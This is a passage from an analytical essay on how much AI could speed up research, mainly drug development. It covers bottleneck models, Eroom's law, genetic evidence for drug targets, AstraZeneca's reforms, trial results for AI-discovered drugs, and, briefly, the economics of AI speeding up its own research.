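Holding experiments fixed is a harsh assumption, because a company that saves money on thinking can pay for more trials. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) allows for this by modeling a laboratory that divides a fixed budget among many tasks, some done by machines and others by people. As machines improve, the laboratory moves money to the tasks that hold it back. If thinking starts with half the budget, this shift doubles each of the ceilings above. For example, when σ is 0.83, the ceiling rises from 32 to 64.

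Jones mostly uses a σ of 0.5, and assumes that machines and other non-labour inputs start with a third of the budget. If machines became infinitely good at what they already do, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, and did them infinitely well, the limit would be 4 times. If it took over 90% of them, the limit would be 225 times. To make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of researchers' tasks, however well it did them, so being able to do most of the tasks speeds up research more than doing some of them extremely well.

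The evidence for a σ of 0.5 is indirect. Jones relies partly on a study he co-wrote, which found strong bottlenecks in nearly all of the hundreds of fields it covered, but it compared the contributions of people, not machines. He also notes that his computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. Like the drug industry's experience with earlier tools, this example is weaker evidence about AI that could do most of a researcher's work. His own model allows a very large speed-up from such AI.

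Jones expects AI to speed up some fields much more than others. In pure mathematics or software design, thinking is nearly the whole job, so AI could speed up progress enormously. He thinks drug development might speed up only modestly, even with superintelligence, because so much of the work is experiments.

He also disputes the idea that fast progress in some fields can make up for slow progress in others. An economy depends more on its slowest-improving parts as the rest become cheap, so bottlenecks between fields add to those within each field. Similarly, someone whose cancer is cured can still die of heart disease or dementia, so a large gain in lifespan would require progress against all of them.

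Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) point out in *AI in Science* that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, has also become more cautious about how soon AI will raise growth. In a 2026 model by Jones and a colleague, automation eventually accelerates growth, but the economy is only 4% larger after 20 years than it would otherwise have been, and 19% larger after 40. Jones also calculates that if AI did all cognitive work without limit, output would rise by only 50%, since cognitive work makes up about a third of the economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse would reply that AI will soon move beyond cognitive work by designing robots and directing the people who build them. Robots could do much of the laboratory work in drug research, but trials would still need human patients.

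### Whether ideas are the problem

The approach assumes that ideas are getting harder to find, which Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Using 45 years of data on US firms, they separate two steps that Bloom and colleagues combine: turning research into ideas, measured by patents, and turning ideas into growth. Firms have been getting more patents for each unit of research, and the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has stayed fairly steady. The decline is in the growth that patents don't account for.

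*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, argues that if a shortage of ideas isn't what slowed growth, the millions of AI researchers in Amodei's "country of geniuses" might not speed it up much. It suggests other possible causes, such as new methods spreading more slowly from the best firms to the rest, slower growth in the labour force, and large companies using political influence to hold off competitors. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests another, that ideas have become harder to sell.

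Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because firms also file them to block rivals or defend themselves in court. Their steady link with productivity growth is some evidence that they are still useful as a measure. In the drug industry, though, a company usually patents a molecule years before it knows whether the molecule works, and most patented molecules never become drugs. Patents per dollar could therefore rise while drugs per dollar fell.

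That would fit Scannell's view that ideas for new drugs are easy to propose but hard to prove. It would also remove one obstacle for an AI workforce, because if ideas aren't running out, many more researchers can work on them before returns diminish. But the new researchers would be adding to the part of drug development that was already working well.

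## What has raised drug success rates before AI

The dispute over AI and medicine depends partly on whether people can deliberately make drug tests more predictive, and whether doing so raises output. The drug industry has some experience with this from the past two decades, when human genetics gave companies a new way to choose targets and AstraZeneca rebuilt its research around making better decisions. Drugs per dollar also stopped falling during this period, though the timing alone doesn't show that better information was the reason.

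### The trend since 2010

According to Scannell's OECD essay, *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel et al., 2020) found that the downward trend broke around 2010 and a modest uptick followed. Approvals have roughly doubled since then. On *Journal Club*, a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020) describe the same result as costs stabilising over ten years. Scannell was more cautious by 2026, telling Lubroth that drugs per billion dollars had "bumped around flat" since 2010.

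Some reports suggest that the decline never ended. For example, Endpoints News' *As Biden signals interest in linking drug prices with R&D costs* covers a study that found rising costs per new drug. Those costs could rise even if Eroom's law has stopped, because the law adjusts for inflation. US prices have risen by about half since 2010, so a drug with the same real cost would now cost about 50% more in nominal dollars.

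By the law's own measure, drugs per dollar of research spending, the break in the trend is hard to dispute. If drugs per dollar had kept halving every nine years, they would have fallen by another 70% by 2026. Because approvals doubled, that fall would have required real research spending to grow almost sevenfold, or about 13% a year, compared with 8% a year during the decline. Bloom and colleagues' data also show a partial recovery after 2007.

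Other measures did get worse. Scannell thinks the industry's recent returns on R&D were probably below its cost of capital, although the new obesity drugs may have raised them a little. Candidates have also become less likely to succeed in human trials. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, puts the chance that a drug entering Phase 1 reaches the market at 6.7% for 2014 to 2023. Earlier editions of the same analysis gave 10.4%, then 9.6%, then 7.9%.

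If approvals doubled while a candidate's odds of approval fell by about a third, companies must have put roughly three times as many candidates into trials. If drugs per dollar also stayed flat, they must have spent about a third less on each candidate. These figures are rough, partly because Chancellor counts a drug once for each disease it is meant to treat.

Companies may have saved money by dropping drugs sooner. More than 75% of candidates passed Phase 1 in 2006 to 2008, but fewer than 40% did in 2021 to 2023. Chancellor attributes the fall to companies increasingly enrolling patients in Phase 1, not just healthy volunteers, and looking for early signs that the drug works. If this mostly removed bad drugs, the survivors should have done better in Phases 2 and 3, but those success rates fell too.

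Crowding in cancer research could have hidden an improvement in drug success rates. Only 4.7% of cancer drugs entering Phase 1 reach the market, and cancer makes up a growing share of research. Many companies pursue the same few cancer targets, which Scannell compares to a gold rush, and they drop drugs that wouldn't stand out from their rivals'.

According to Scannell, Ringel and colleagues explain the uptick in terms of both rare diseases and better information. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can identify patients with the fault and build a laboratory model that shares it. Such a model is likely to predict how those patients will respond. Genetics has been much less useful for modelling common diseases. Pammolli et al. (2020) list the use of biomarkers in cancer research among the signs of a turnaround, and mention the hypothesis that the industry needed time to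 absorb the new genomic science.

However, a shift toward rare diseases could have raised approvals without any improvement in tests. Drugs for rare diseases usually compete with fewer cheap generics and need smaller trials. The number of eligible patients per new drug also fell, which suggests that a change in what companies worked on caused at least part of the rise in approvals.

### Support from human genetics

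Genetic differences between people can act as natural experiments. People who inherit a variant that disables one copy of the gene PCSK9 tend to have low cholesterol and less heart disease. This suggested that blocking the protein this gene encodes would help other people, and drugs that do this have helped them.

In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), Minikel, Painter and colleagues measured how much more often drugs succeed when genetic evidence supports them. For 29,476 pairings of a drug target and a disease that companies had pursued since 2000, they checked whether genetic studies linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one. About 7% of the pairings had this support, and once in Phase 1, these were 2.6 times as likely as the others to lead to a marketed drug. The advantage was greatest in Phases 2 and 3, where trials test whether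 a drug works. For diseases caused by a single gene, where researchers can be surer which gene is responsible, the ratio was 3.7.

*The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimate with far more genetic data and found a similar ratio of 2.76. The ratio rose to 4.8 for targets where a variant changed the protein itself and the gene affected a moderate range of diseases. This higher ratio may be lower for new drugs, because the researchers chose these criteria by studying past approvals.

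Tsepilov and colleagues adjusted for the possibility that genetic support is more common in fields where drugs succeed anyway, and for the size of the genetic studies. The odds ratio for approval fell only from 3.62 to 3.14. *Human genetics as a model for target validation* cites an earlier analysis as evidence against another possible explanation, that successful drugs prompt researchers to study their targets. That analysis found a ratio of 1.8 even when it used only genome-wide studies, which scan all the genes and don't single out famous ones.

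A bigger problem is that researchers found most of the genetic support after companies had chosen the targets. The first drug to act on the GLP-1 receptor, for instance, went on sale in 2005, but the genetic evidence for that target in Tsepilov and colleagues' data comes from a later study of US veterans. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* therefore describes the benefit to companies of choosing targets this way in advance as unclear. Still, the late discovery has one advantage, because companies can't have tried harder with these drugs on the basis of evidence they didn't have. King, Davis and Degner (2019) found in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* that, for single-gene diseases, the evidence also predicted later successes.

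Genetics mainly raises the base rate. The genetic evidence came from the DNA and health records of patients and volunteers, many of them in national biobanks. Cheaper instruments made this data affordable to collect, and computing made it more useful. A variant often lies near several genes, so researchers have to work out which one it affects. In Tsepilov and colleagues' machine-learning model, 11.5% of these predictions were wrong, compared with 27% in the previous version.

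### AstraZeneca's 5R reforms

AstraZeneca produced many drug candidates in the late 2000s but launched very few new drugs. BioPharma Dive reports that the company spent $38.2 billion on R&D in roughly the decade to 2014 and launched four new drugs. Mene Pangalos, who joined in 2010 to help fix its research, said in an interview with Mike Rea, *Mene Pangalos, AstraZeneca*, that the company had ranked second in the industry by number of candidates and second from bottom by launches.

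AstraZeneca reviewed its own small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 in *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014). Only 15% of the candidates that entered Phase 2 passed, about half the industry's rate. Projects with stronger evidence for the target, especially genetic evidence, were less likely to fail.

Pangalos found that the company often learned nothing from its failures. When a schizophrenia drug failed, he would ask whether it had reached its target in the brain, and nobody knew. The company therefore couldn't tell whether the drug was bad or the theory behind it was wrong. Managers had rewarded scientists for the number of candidates they produced, so scientists became good at getting candidates to the next stage of development. For instance, they would lower a dose to avoid safety problems without checking that the lower dose still had an effect.

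AstraZeneca's reforms required each project to show that it had what the company called the "5Rs": the right target, tissue, safety profile, patients and commercial potential. "Right tissue" meant measuring whether a drug reached its target and acted on it, including in people. "Right patients" meant testing a drug first in those most likely to benefit, even if they were a small market. The company also began rewarding scientists for evidence that a drug's mechanism worked and for "good kills", meaning well-judged decisions to stop a project.

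According to Endpoints News' *AstraZeneca's outgoing R&D chief Mene Pangalos reflects on a 14-year R&D turnaround*, the share of AstraZeneca's candidates that got through Phase 3 rose from 4% to 19% in 2012 to 2016, while the industry average fell from 6% to 4%. Luck alone would probably move a company with terrible results back towards the average, but not to nearly five times that level.

The company also narrowed its research to cancer, respiratory disease, and heart, kidney and metabolic disease. Cancer and respiratory disease have the lowest success rates of all in Chancellor's figures, so leaving difficult areas such as neuroscience doesn't obviously explain the company's improvement. Its choice of targets within those diseases is a more plausible alternative explanation. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) objects that the results cover well-established targets and conventional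 types of drug, and that novel biology would be a better test.

The 19% is also less reliable than it looks. Few candidates could complete Phase 3 within five years, so the figure must largely combine the pass rates of different drugs at different stages. Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Six decades of evidence* that AstraZeneca changed so much at once that nobody can tell which reform mattered most. Several of them belong to groups that oppose animal experiments, and they were disputing how much can be learned from the reforms about animal testing. But the improvement seems to have lasted. The Royal Society credits Pangalos with helping AstraZeneca launch more than 20 new medicines and raise its productivity more than sixfold.

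### Large gains that few companies used

These two cases suggest that better information can multiply success rates, yet the industry's average success rate fell. For genetics, the main reason is that companies have hardly used it. Minikel and colleagues found genetic support for 4.8% of the pairings in active trials and 4.2% of those that companies had abandoned. Even if support makes a drug 2.6 times as likely to succeed, that increase would raise the average success rate by only about 1%. These figures cover inherited variants, not the tumour mutations that companies use to match cancer drugs with patients, but genetic target selection is still unlikely to explain the end of a sixty-year decline.

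Genetic evidence may still raise the average success rate. When companies started from a genetic finding, they began a trial an average of 13 years after the finding and won approval an average of 21 years after it. Much of the evidence dates from about 2019 onwards, so at that pace the resulting drugs would arrive around 2040. If every candidate had genetic support, and such candidates remained 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it, the average success rate would be about 2.4 times as high. That would offset at most 11 years of decline under Eroom's law.

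Sceptics can fairly say that drugs per dollar are still at around a hundredth of their 1950 level, after decades of better tools and about sixteen years of a flat trend. Optimists can reply that a flat trend is a large improvement on the earlier decline. They have less reason to credit better information for that improvement, given the falling success rates and the move into rare diseases. But the flat trend is also poor evidence that better information doesn't work, since most companies barely tried it. Minikel and colleagues looked at targets that had already reached human trials and had genetic support for at least one disease. They found that companies had put 17 times as much effort into using these targets against diseases without that support as against diseases with it.

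This weakens the case for forecasts of rapid change from AI. If companies can for years make little use of something that doubles their odds of success, they could also be slow to act on an AI system's advice.

### Whether the gains had to wait for data from people

AstraZeneca could probably have reformed sooner without any new science. Pangalos calls the 5Rs "bleeding obvious", and the company worked them out from its own records. An AI system could do that kind of review cheaply and would have no job to lose if it recommended stopping a project. But much of the review's advice was to collect more data from people, such as whether a drug was acting on its target in patients. With better reasoning, the company would have known what to measure, but it would still have had to run the trial.

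Genetics depended on human data from the start. Nobody could have worked out how losing PCSK9 affects heart disease just by thinking about the gene. But researchers didn't have to wait decades for each answer, because they could compare people who were already ill with people who weren't. Their main constraint was the cost of reading DNA and recruiting enough participants. This is some of the best historical support for Amodei's argument about tools, since inventing cheap sequencing earlier would probably have led to better drug targets earlier.

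A more capable researcher would also have plenty of existing human data to use. Companies have tested only about 1% of the gene-disease pairings that have genetic support. Most of the rest probably won't lead to drugs, so the hard part is choosing among them. In type 2 diabetes, 4 of the 19 genes known to cause inherited forms of the disease are targets of marketed drugs. Of the 217 genes that genome-wide studies had linked to the disease before 2020, only one that lacked this stronger evidence of causation had become the target of a marketed drug.

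Researchers have sometimes made tests more predictive without data from patients. The hepatitis C replicons worked because scientists could put the cause of the disease, the virus, into a dish. This is much harder for a disease such as Alzheimer's, because they are less sure what causes it.

Scannell's own company, Etheros, is instead combining evidence from different animal models. He told Lubroth that its compounds had protected nerve cells in 12 studies of macaques, rats, mice and pigs, where the causes of damage ranged from spinal injury to normal ageing. Each model is probably a poor guide to people, but he hopes that they are wrong for different reasons, which he jokingly calls "uncorrelated wrongness". If so, their agreement would be strong evidence. Four tests that each had an r of 0.3, with independent errors, would have a combined r of about 0.53. AI could help find such combinations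 in old animal studies, but only trials in people can show whether the errors were independent.

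## What AI-discovered drugs have shown so far

Companies have been testing AI-discovered drugs in humans for about a decade. The results give some early evidence on whether AI has helped researchers better predict which drugs will succeed or has mostly helped them find more candidates faster.

### The first count

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, made the first systematic count of these drugs. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotech companies, which built their research around AI from the start. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives their numbers. Since 2015, 75 of the companies' compounds had entered trials. Of the 24 with Phase 1 results, 21 succeeded, or about 87%, compared with a historical average of 40 to 65%. Of the ten with Phase 2 results, four succeeded,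 which is about the usual rate.

These samples are very small. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 68 to 97% for the Phase 1 rate and from 12 to 74% for the Phase 2 rate. So the Phase 1 rate looks better than the historical average, though only just. The Phase 2 rate is compatible with AI having nearly doubled the chance of success or cut it by more than two thirds.

The definition was also broad, covering new molecules, antibodies and vaccines, as well as old drugs that AI had matched to a new disease and drugs for which AI had found only the target. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies apply the label to anything from one AI-assisted step to a whole discovery programme. Many of the results came from the companies' own announcements, according to the paper, and companies have more reason to publicise a success than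 a failure.

Other counts differ so much that they are hard to compare. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that PitchBook, a financial data company, found only 10 completed trials by AI-focused biotechs. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy, cites a conference abstract that counted 117 drugs in human trials by December 2025. Sixty had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2, whether or not they succeeded, which is fewer Phase 2 results than Jayatunga and colleagues had found two years earlier.

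The best update comes from the IQVIA Institute, part of a company that runs clinical trials. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a 75% Phase 1 success rate for AI-enabled drugs at small companies over the latest three years, well above the rate for other drugs at similar companies. Comparing similar companies is fairer than using the historical average, because a small company with one promising drug has a strong incentive to push it into Phase 2, whether or not it used AI. Phase 2 success rates were about the same for both groups, and there were too few Phase 3 results to analyse. IQVIA checked that AI had been involved in each programme, which made its sample more reliable but also small.

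### What each phase tests

The gap between the two phases makes sense because they test different things. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule: whether the body absorbs it, how long it lasts and whether it does harm. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* therefore interprets the results as a sign that AI is good at making molecules with drug-like properties but hasn't yet reduced the risk that acting on the chosen target won't help patients.

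The division isn't perfect. A drug for a good target can fail Phase 2 because too little of it reaches the diseased tissue, and a well-made molecule can fail Phase 1 because healthy cells need the protein it blocks. Software also doesn't reliably prevent toxicity. Schrödinger, a company known for simulating how molecules bind, stopped developing its cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths in Phase 1.

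AI companies may also have chosen easier problems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. IQVIA's data support this, since most programmes in its sample used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. If easier problems explain the good Phase 1 results, the ordinary Phase 2 results are slightly disappointing, because a well-understood target ought to help in Phase 2 too.

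Even if the whole Phase 1 improvement is real, it would offset only two to four years of decline under Eroom's law if AI changes nothing in later phases. Raising Phase 1 success from 52% to 87% would mean companies need 40% fewer candidates for each approved drug, but they would save only on Phase 1 and the work before human trials. Sertkaya and Berger's figures imply that this would cut the cost of each approved drug by roughly 12 to 26%, depending on how much of the early-trial spending goes on Phase 1.

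### New targets: rentosertib and BEN-2293

IntuitionLabs reports that no AI-discovered drug had won full FDA approval by the end of July 2026. The broadest definition would include baricitinib, an arthritis drug that was already on sale when BenevolentAI used its software to identify it as a possible COVID-19 treatment in early 2020. The FDA approved that use in 2022, but AI did not discover the molecule or its original target.

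Rentosertib is the clearest case of AI both finding a drug target and designing the drug. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, Insilico Medicine's software analysed molecular data from patients' tissue, identified a protein called TNIK as a new target, and then generated and refined molecules to block it. This took about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years.

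Insilico's Phase 2a trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety but also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out after a deep breath. That amount rose by an average of 98.4 mL at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo.

That is encouraging for a disease in which lung capacity normally declines, but each group had only about 18 people. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in the high-dose group alone ran from 10.9 to 185.9 mL. If the placebo results were about as variable, the interval for the difference between the two groups would run from roughly zero to 240 mL. Only 67% of the high-dose group completed treatment, compared with 88% on placebo. Across the trial, seven people stopped because of liver problems, though four were also taking nintedanib,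 an existing treatment that can affect the liver.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of the drug. The trial will treat about 320 people for 52 weeks, so results are unlikely before 2028. Human trials of the drug began in 2021 and will therefore have taken at least seven years, compared with about three years saved in the laboratory.

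BenevolentAI also used AI to choose a target, this time for eczema. Its software searched a "knowledge graph", a network of recorded links between genes, proteins, drugs and diseases. The resulting drug, BEN-2293, was safe in a 28-day Phase 2a trial of 91 adults but did not meet its goals for reducing itch and inflammation. The molecule had the safety that Phase 1 trials test for, but the idea that acting on this target would treat eczema seems to have been wrong.

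### Better molecules: zasocitinib and GB-0895

Zasocitinib, a once-daily psoriasis pill, has the strongest results so far, although people disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered. According to Kulkarni, Nimbus Therapeutics designed it on Schrödinger's platform. Takeda later bought it, and because of that deal *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) calls it a $4 billion drug. Pharma Now describes the platform as more than 30 years of physics-based molecular simulation, with machine learning added gradually. Scannell could reasonably classify it with the computational chemistry that the industry used while its productivity declined.

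Takeda compared zasocitinib with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill, in two Phase 3 trials of 693 and 1,108 participants. Chovatiya (2026) reports in *Q&A* that after 16 weeks, 77% and 74% of patients on zasocitinib had a clear or almost clear scalp, compared with 7% and 13% on placebo. A third trial compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, a newer pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. Campbell (2026) reports in *EADV 2026* that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. The FDA expects to decide on approval in the first quarter of 2027.

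Software didn't find zasocitinib's target. Chu notes in *Takeda’s zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial* that deucravacitinib, sold as Sotyktu, was the first drug of its kind. But the head-to-head trial shows that a better molecule for a known target can make a large difference to patients. For every four or five people treated, about one more got completely clear skin with zasocitinib than with deucravacitinib. If simulation counts as AI, this is good evidence for the hope that AI will raise the base rate through better design.

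Generate:Biomedicines is testing the same hope with GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that it engineered with AI. The antibody blocks TSLP, a protein that an approved asthma drug already targets. It stays in the body for a long time, with a half-life of about 89 days in a Phase 1 trial of 96 patients, so patients might need fewer injections. In December 2025, the company began the first of two Phase 3 trials, which are to enrol about 1,600 people in total. Insilico called its own trial, which started nine months later, the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI, so the two companies evidently disagree about which drugs fit that description.

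### Reading cells and mice: REC-994 and ulotaront

Recursion Pharmaceuticals uses AI to analyze its lab tests. It photographs human cells in which a disease gene is switched off, then uses software to look for compounds that make the cells look healthy again. Recursion used this approach to identify an existing compound, REC-994, as a possible treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed.

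In a Phase 2 trial of 62 people, lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo. With about 20 people in each group, the difference was four or five patients. Longer follow-up didn't confirm the benefit, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025 along with two others. *AI in Drug Discovery* attributes the decision partly to limited efficacy. Rentosertib's lung results come from similarly small groups, which is a good reason to wait for its Phase 3 trial.

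Ulotaront, a schizophrenia drug, got further before it failed. Its developers found it with a system that films mice and uses machine learning to classify how a compound changes their behaviour. It did well in Phase 2, but in 2023 Sumitomo announced that it had failed two Phase 3 trials. Patients on placebo improved a lot in those trials, so the drug may work better than the results suggest. Still, the failure is close to what Scannell warns about, because mice can't report symptoms such as hearing voices, even if the software classified their behaviour perfectly. MedCity News (2023) lists schizophrenia, eczema and cancer among the diseases in which AI-discovered drugs had recently disappointed.

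### Speed and numbers

The evidence that AI saves time before human trials is much stronger. BioSpace cites figures for 22 Insilico drug candidates. Each took 12 to 18 months to get from the start of the project to the choice of a molecule for preclinical development, which usually takes two and a half to four years. These figures are largely the company's own claims, but several other companies report similar savings.

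Faster early research hasn't guaranteed success in trials. DSP-1181, which Exscientia designed with Sumitomo for obsessive-compulsive disorder, is often called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. The early research took less than a year instead of about four and a half years. Sumitomo began Phase 1 in January 2020 and abandoned the drug two years later because it hadn't met the trial's criteria.

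Not every well-funded AI company gets to patients quickly. Isomorphic Labs, the sister company of Google DeepMind that builds on AlphaFold, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but hadn't announced a drug in human trials by the end of July. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had moved the target for its first trials from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. The median AI company took 6.5 years from its founding to its first Phase 1 trial, according to the conference abstract that IntuitionLabs cites.

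The number of candidates has also grown, though it is hard to say by how much. One industry tracker counted more than 173 AI-designed drugs in clinical development in early 2026, up from about two dozen in late 2023. But Jayatunga and colleagues had already found 67 in trials in 2023, so the increase was either about sevenfold or less than threefold, depending on which 2023 figure is right.

Outside medicine, a well-known estimate of AI's effect on scientific output is unreliable. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials when they had an AI tool. MIT reviewed the paper and announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

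The table classifies the main drugs by what AI contributed and which of the four quantities it seems to have changed.

| Drug | What AI contributed | Result so far | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Target, molecule and speed | Promising small Phase 2a trial; now in Phase 3 | Time; perhaps base rate |
| BEN-2293 | Target | Failed Phase 2a | No visible gain in base rate |
| Zasocitinib | Molecule, mostly through physics simulation | Succeeded in Phase 3; under FDA review | Base rate |
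| GB-0895 | Molecule | In Phase 3 | Perhaps base rate |
| REC-994 | Reading images of cells | Stopped after Phase 2 | Number of candidates; no visible gain in validity |
| Ulotaront | Reading the behaviour of mice | Failed Phase 3 | Number of candidates; no visible gain in validity |
| DSP-1181 | Molecule and speed | Stopped after Phase 1 | Time |

### Where AI effort has gone

A 2026 perspective in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, which Bender led and Scannell co-wrote, considers why the drug industry's widespread use of AI has not shown up in its productivity figures. Shaywitz (2026), another co-author, describes its argument in *AI in Drug R&D*. The team modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and the probability of success at different stages, and found that raising clinical success, especially around Phase 2, would help most. Yet much AI work focuses on finding molecules that bind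 to a target, because researchers have plenty of binding data. Public databases list more than a million molecules known to be biologically active, but only a few thousand drugs have ever reached the market.

Bender and colleagues also object to how researchers judge AI models. Two models can have the same overall accuracy while one is better at picking out the few compounds worth pursuing and the other is better at rejecting dangerous ones. A team with thousands of cheap candidates needs a different kind of model from a team deciding whether to pay for a Phase 3 trial. Bender and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a model improves a project's decisions, such as which compound to advance or which weak programme to stop.

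Shaywitz compares this with an essay by Daphne Koller, the founder of the AI drug company insitro. Koller divides the work into finding what causes a disease, making a drug that acts on the cause, and matching the drug to patients. She thinks AI has made most of its progress on the second task, and that the industry now makes good drugs for the wrong targets. About a quarter of the drug-target pairs in the industry's 2024 pipeline involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. Zasocitinib is partly a counterexample to Koller's argument, since patients benefited from a better drug for a target that earlier drugs had already acted on. But this approach works only for diseases with a known target, and Alzheimer's disease doesn't have a very good one.

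Koller also explains that AI improves faster at tasks where results can be checked sooner. Checking whether AI-written code runs can take seconds, and a chemist can often measure binding within days. Finding out whether a drug slows a brain disease may take years, however much computing power a company has.

### Attempts to improve the tests

Some companies do aim at predictive validity. Koller wants to measure how human cells respond when researchers disturb them, and to use AI to build models of particular diseases. She doesn't think useful medicines require a complete model of the body. Noetik has a similar aim, and Scannell praised it for starting from human data. Axiom wants to predict toxicity.

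Toxicity predictions are the easiest to check, but the best-known result comes from human tissue rather than AI. In 2022 the company Emulate published a test of its "liver chip", a small device lined with living human liver cells, on 27 drugs with known effects on the liver. The chips detected 87% of the toxic drugs and didn't wrongly flag any safe ones. That is far better than the weak laboratory test Scannell described from around 2017, but 27 drugs is a small sample, and distinguishing two good tests can take hundreds of drugs.

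An AI model that predicts toxicity may have been trained on the same drugs that researchers use to test it. To show that it works on new drugs, its developers would need to record predictions for molecules it wasn't trained on before they enter trials, then publish all the results, including the wrong predictions. Drug companies could help by sharing data on compounds they have abandoned.

A test that predicts benefit is harder to validate. Shaywitz, who worked on biological markers at Merck nearly two decades ago, recalls how much evidence a team needed before it would stop a programme because of one. Persuading a regulator to accept a marker in place of patients' outcomes was harder still. He points out that a test doesn't require a full understanding of the disease. It could use human genetics, or even a pattern that AI found and nobody can explain, as long as someone has shown that it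 predicts patients' outcomes.

### How many results would be enough

An improvement in predictive validity would most likely show up in Phase 2 results. If the usual success rate is 40% and AI raised it to 60%, researchers would need results from about 50 programmes to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. To detect a rise to 50%, they would need about 190. Jayatunga and colleagues had results from ten. At the current pace, a large improvement could become visible within several years, but a modest one might not be clear until well into the 2030s.

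Even a clear rise wouldn't show that the tests had become more predictive. A company's drugs succeed more often if its tests reject more of the bad ones, but also if it starts with better candidates or chooses easier diseases. Separating these explanations is as hard as measuring r, because in both cases nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done in patients. Researchers could at least compare AI-discovered drugs with others for the same target, as Takeda did with zasocitinib. This would isolate the effect of a better molecule, though not of a better target.

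The results also lag well behind the technology. Insilico had designed rentosertib by 2021, and most drugs that companies are designing with 2026 AI models won't have Phase 2 results until around 2030. The drugs tested so far came from software that scored molecules, searched databases or classified images while people directed the research. Their ordinary Phase 2 success rate supports Scannell's doubts about that kind of software. It is much weaker evidence against Amodei's virtual biologist, which would direct the research itself.

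## Whether the drug record applies to AI research and takeoff speed

An AI system that directed research could also direct research on AI. If it improved its own software, the next version would be a better researcher, whereas a new drug doesn't help anyone discover the next one. Someone could therefore accept everything Scannell and Teslo say about medicine and still expect AI to improve very quickly. Whether the drug record counts against that expectation depends on the kind of acceleration they expect.

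### Three accelerations

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, from a technology explosion, in which it speeds up progress across many fields, and an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories.

Research on AI software needs no patients, and a company can try a new algorithm on its own chips without a regulator's approval. Drug research is therefore at best an analogy, useful mostly for showing how cheap tests can mislead. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a software feedback loop has a roughly even chance of continuing to accelerate, because in several areas of software, doubling research effort seems to have more than doubled performance.

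The drug record is direct evidence about the technology explosion, because medicine is one of the fields that would have to speed up. It is probably a fair guide to other fields where tests are slow and expensive, but a poor guide to mathematics.

Industrial growth has the least in common with drug research. A factory copies a design that already works, and its owner can quickly see whether a new robot does its job. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once robots replace human labour, industrial output could double every few years or even months. Institutions could still slow this growth, as they slow drug trials. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

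The accelerations could also reinforce one another. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one research sector helps the others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years when AI takes over all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. So software might not have to sustain the acceleration alone.

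### How fields test their ideas

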